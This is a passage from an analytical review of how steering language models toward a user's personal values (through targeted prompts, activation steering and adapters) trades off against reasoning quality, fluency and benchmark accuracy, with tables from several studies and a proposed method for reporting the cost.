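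The table shows these scores and how much rank correlation each method gained per point of logic lost. Both the gain and the loss are relative to the unsteered model.

| What the model received | Llama, logic | Qwen, logic | Gemini, logic | Llama, gain per point | Qwen, gain per point | Gemini, gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 4.00 | 4.07 | 4.03 | | | |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 3.64 | 2.90 | 3.73 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
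| Targeted prompt | 3.81 | 3.49 | 3.67 | 1.31 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Activation steering alone | 3.46 | 3.24 | | 0.38 | 0.30 | |
| Adapters alone | 3.70 | 3.98 | | 0.83 | 1.66 | |
| Targeted prompt and activation steering | 3.16 | 2.74 | | 0.42 | 0.34 | |
| Targeted prompt and adapters | 3.41 | 3.30 | | 0.67 | 0.64 | |

The targeted prompt has the best ratio of steering gained to helpfulness lost on Llama and Gemini. Adapters alone have a better ratio on Qwen, but they changed the advice so little that the correlation reached only 0.25, compared with 0.54 for the targeted prompt.

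Further gains in fidelity came with larger losses in logic. On Llama, the targeted prompt raised the fidelity correlation from 0.13 to 0.37 and lowered the logic score from 4.00 to 3.81. Adding adapters raised the correlation to 0.52 but lowered logic to 3.41, a gain of only 0.37 in correlation per point of logic lost. Adding activation steering instead of adapters gave worse results on both measures (0.48 and 3.16). On Qwen, adding activation steering to the prompt lowered logic by 0.74 points and raised the correlation by just 0.002.

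Even the targeted prompt's list of lower priorities slightly reduces helpfulness. Removing it raised Llama's logic score from 3.81 to 3.88 but lowered the correlation by 0.07. The list therefore adds about 1.0 of correlation per point of logic score lost, a much better rate than adding adapters to the prompt achieves.

The activation-steering results for Llama come from settings the researchers had chosen to protect logic. They tried different strengths and layers, and gave equal weight to logic and the gain in the target values. They tuned the settings for Qwen less thoroughly, which may be why its score with the prompt and activation steering fell below adequate.

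The loss in helpfulness also depends on which values are targeted. With the targeted prompt alone, Llama's responses averaged 3.86 for helpfulness when both target values were socially focused and 3.68 when both were personally focused, such as achievement and power. Adding activation steering lowered the average for personally focused values by 0.90, to 2.78, compared with a drop of 0.65 across all responses.

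### Is the advice worse, or is the judge biased?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge partly penalises the values themselves. Personally focused responses scored 0.18 lower than socially focused ones, even though, they argue, the targeted prompt changes only which values a response emphasises and not how the model reasons.

They also had 52 people rate 299 of the responses using the judge's instructions. The raters didn't know which method had produced each response.

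| Method | People | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.10 | 3.97 | 0.13 |
| Targeted prompt | 4.04 | 3.88 | 0.16 |
| Targeted prompt and adapters | 3.88 | 3.41 | 0.47 |

The strongest method lowered helpfulness by 0.56 points in the judge's ratings but by 0.22 in people's ratings, a loss about 60 per cent smaller. Using people's ratings, the method gains roughly 1.8 of correlation per point of helpfulness lost, which makes the trade-off look much better.

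The human figures are rough, though. Two people rating the same response agreed only slightly more than chance (0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the judge's agreement with individual people was 0.21. With about 180 ratings per method, and assuming individual ratings typically vary by about a point, the margin of error on a difference between two methods is around 0.2. The true loss could therefore be anywhere from about zero to 0.4, but it is probably smaller than the judge's figure.

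This is good evidence that the judge exaggerates how much adapters reduce helpfulness, but weaker evidence that it does so because of the values. The published human ratings aren't split by type of value, so they don't show whether people rate ambitious and caring advice equally. The pattern of disagreement also doesn't quite fit that explanation. The targeted prompt raised the correlation by 0.24, but the difference between people's ratings and the judge's grew by only 0.03. Adapters raised the correlation by a further 0.15, and the difference grew by 0.31. If the judge were rating responses lower because of their values, the difference should have grown more with the prompt. The judge may instead have penalised the adapters' style, or it may penalise values only when a response expresses them strongly.

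The argument about the targeted prompt also assumes that a prompt can't make reasoning worse. Yet the full-profile prompt lowered Qwen's score by 1.17 points, twice as much as the targeted prompt did, while matching people's values less well, so values alone can't explain the larger drop. In the published example of a full-profile answer, about the residency and the neighbours' medication, the model says that staying home would prioritise "face-to-face relationships", apparently because it misunderstood "face", Schwartz's term for protecting one's public image.

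The questions where both target values were personally focused may also be harder to answer well, which would lower the scores even if there were no bias and steering did no damage. Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't report how the unsteered model scored on those questions.

Activation steering probably does make answers worse. Used alone on Llama, it matched people's values slightly less well than the targeted prompt did, but lowered the logic score almost three times as much. If the judge were only penalising answers for their values, the two drops should have been about the same. The example answers also suggest that quality falls. With the prompt and activation steering combined, the model recommends the residency but also warns that "staying with the residency" could mean missing the chance to create something impactful. It never mentions the neighbours or the newborn twins, or says who would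 deliver the medication, which even Clara would want to know, though she might like the recommendation.

No person rated the logic of responses produced with activation steering, so the scores of 3.16 and 2.78 come from the judge alone. They may well be too low, but we can't tell by how much.

Another possible cause is that the judge received the scenario and the response, but not the user's values. Its instructions penalise invented facts, so it might have marked down a response for a phrase such as "your drive for personal achievement" if the scenario didn't mention that drive. The human raters had the same rule but may have applied it less strictly. Giving the judge the user's profile would be an easy way to test this.

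The researchers could also test the judge for bias directly, using the two short, opposing answers that come with each scenario. If the judge gives the achievement side a lower logic score than the benevolence side before any steering, it is probably biased towards benevolence.

### Does the text stay fluent?

The fluency figures don't suggest that steering toward rare values reduces fluency more than steering toward common ones. Zheng and colleagues, whose system writes a separate comment for each value, measured how often these comments were repetitive or gibberish. The table shows their results for the ten Schwartz values.

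| Value | Repetition (%) | Gibberish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 13.5 | 10.6 |
| Conformity | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| Benevolence | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| Power | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| Achievement | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| Security | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Stimulation | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Self-direction | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| Tradition | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Hedonism | 8.8 | 2.6 |

Steering models toward universalism produced the most gibberish, although it ranks near the top of their default profiles. Steering toward hedonism, which ranks near the bottom, produced the least, and power and achievement were in the middle. Outside the Schwartz values, steering toward truthfulness (11.8 per cent) and fairness (9.7 per cent) also produced a lot of gibberish, though most developers want models to show both.

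The method made a bigger difference than the value:

| How the system steers | Repetition (%) | Gibberish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that sets the size of each push | 17.3 | 0.7 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| Difference between average activations | 15.3 | 11.9 |

The figures for single values presumably combine all three methods, because the first one almost never produced gibberish. The other two methods push by a fixed amount even if the text already expresses the value. That might explain the universalism result, since a model that already favours a value could easily be pushed too far. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

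These flaws may not reach the user, because a second model reads the comments and writes the final answer. Zheng and colleagues also report that steering raised perplexity by about 15 per cent, from 13.98 to 16.05. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and it rises when the text becomes less natural.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh may have understated how well activation steering can work because they calculated their directions with principal component analysis, which relies on variation among the differences between paired texts. If every pair differed in exactly the same way, there would be no variation to find, but averaging the differences would give a perfect direction.

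Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tested averaging and principal component analysis on seven behaviours in an older Llama model, and averaging did better on all seven. For wealth seeking, it raised the average probability of the desired answer to 64 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for principal component analysis. A more accurate direction might achieve the same fidelity with a smaller push, which would harm the reasoning less. But averaging also produced the most gibberish in Zheng and colleagues' test, so it isn't clearly the better choice for advice.

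### Does the model still know its facts?

Researchers often use MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to check whether steering damages a model more generally. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used MMLU and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. For each of the ten Schwartz values, they fine-tuned three small models to rate that value as unimportant while keeping their usual ratings for the other nine.

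On average, MMLU scores fell by 2.3 percentage points for Falcon, 1.3 for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen. Maths scores fell by 0.2, 2.0 and 1.3 points respectively. Some of this loss may be unrelated to values, because training the models to answer survey questions with a single number could itself make them slightly worse at other tasks. The researchers trained a control version on the same questions with the ratings unchanged, but they compared the benchmark scores with those of the original models instead. They also only lowered values in this test, whereas Clara needs power raised too.

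*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how the loss in helpfulness changes with steering strength. The researchers steered 11 models toward or away from moral foundations such as care and authority, then tested each model on 2,000 MMLU questions. At steering strengths up to 20 per cent of the typical size of a model's activations, no model lost more than 2.25 points, and nine lost less than one. However, one of those nine scored only 26 per cent before steering, about the same as guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

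Stronger steering reduced helpfulness more in some models. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct away from the foundations, its helpfulness score fell by 0.6 points at 20 per cent strength, 2.0 at 30 per cent and 2.85 at 40 per cent. Steering toward them never lowered the score by more than 0.9 points. The 70-billion-parameter version lost at most 0.3 points in either direction.

These results are also averages, but the same study gives a reason to expect that steering toward some values reduces helpfulness more than steering toward others. On the small Llama model, a push of a given size moved questionnaire scores for care almost six times as far as those for authority. Changing both scores by the same amount would take a push roughly six times as large for authority, and larger pushes can lower accuracy. Steering toward either of two values could therefore reduce helpfulness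 equally when the pushes are the same size, but much more for one of them when the scores change by the same amount. Authority here means respect for leaders and tradition, so the result doesn't show that steering toward power greatly reduces helpfulness.

Small losses can also mean that steering barely worked. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models' MMLU scores stayed almost unchanged, but these models were also two to four times less responsive to steering than their pretrained versions. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma was the easiest model to steer and also lost the most accuracy. Its score on a multilingual version of MMLU fell from 60.8 to 53.0 per cent when the researchers steered it toward the cultural values of four countries. Qwen's fell from 73.4 to 70.4 per cent, and Llama's changed comparatively little.

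An overall score can hide losses in particular subjects. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B toward Chinese social values and found that scores dropped most in the humanities, possibly because those questions are closer to social and cultural values. Steering every layer also made the model's text less varied and expressed the values less well than steering selected layers.

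Advice is probably more like the humanities questions than maths, but none of these tests resembles it closely. A model can choose the right answer from four options and still write advice that contradicts itself. Knowledge and maths scores also don't measure whether a steered model still follows the user's other instructions, such as a word limit.

### How to report the cost

Testing at a single steering strength can't show whether rare values reduce helpfulness more, because the same strength can match the user's profile more closely for some values than for others. Suppose that steering toward either power or benevolence at strength 1 lowers the reasoning score by 0.2 points. Suppose also that benevolence reaches a correlation of 0.6 with the user's profile at that strength, while power reaches 0.6 only at strength 3, where the score has dropped by 0.8 points. Steering toward power then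 lowers the score four times as much for the same fidelity.

Researchers should plot a curve of quality against fidelity for each value, measuring both at several steering strengths. For activation steering, they can vary how far they shift the activations. For adapters, they can scale the added weights, and for prompts, they can add more statements describing the value. Each curve should start from the unsteered model's scores on the same questions, so that low scores caused by hard questions aren't blamed on steering.

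People who hold the value should score each response twice, once for its reasoning and once for how useful they would find the advice. A second group, who give the value low priority, should score the same responses for reasoning only. If only the second group's reasoning scores fall as steering gets stronger, the drop probably reflects disagreement with the value. If both groups' reasoning scores fall, the reasoning has probably become worse.

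For people who put power first, usefulness might well rise at first as steering gets stronger, because the unsteered advice suits them badly, and then fall once the text starts to contradict or repeat itself. For people who put benevolence first, usefulness could peak at a much lower strength, so using one strength for everyone would probably serve at least one of the groups badly.
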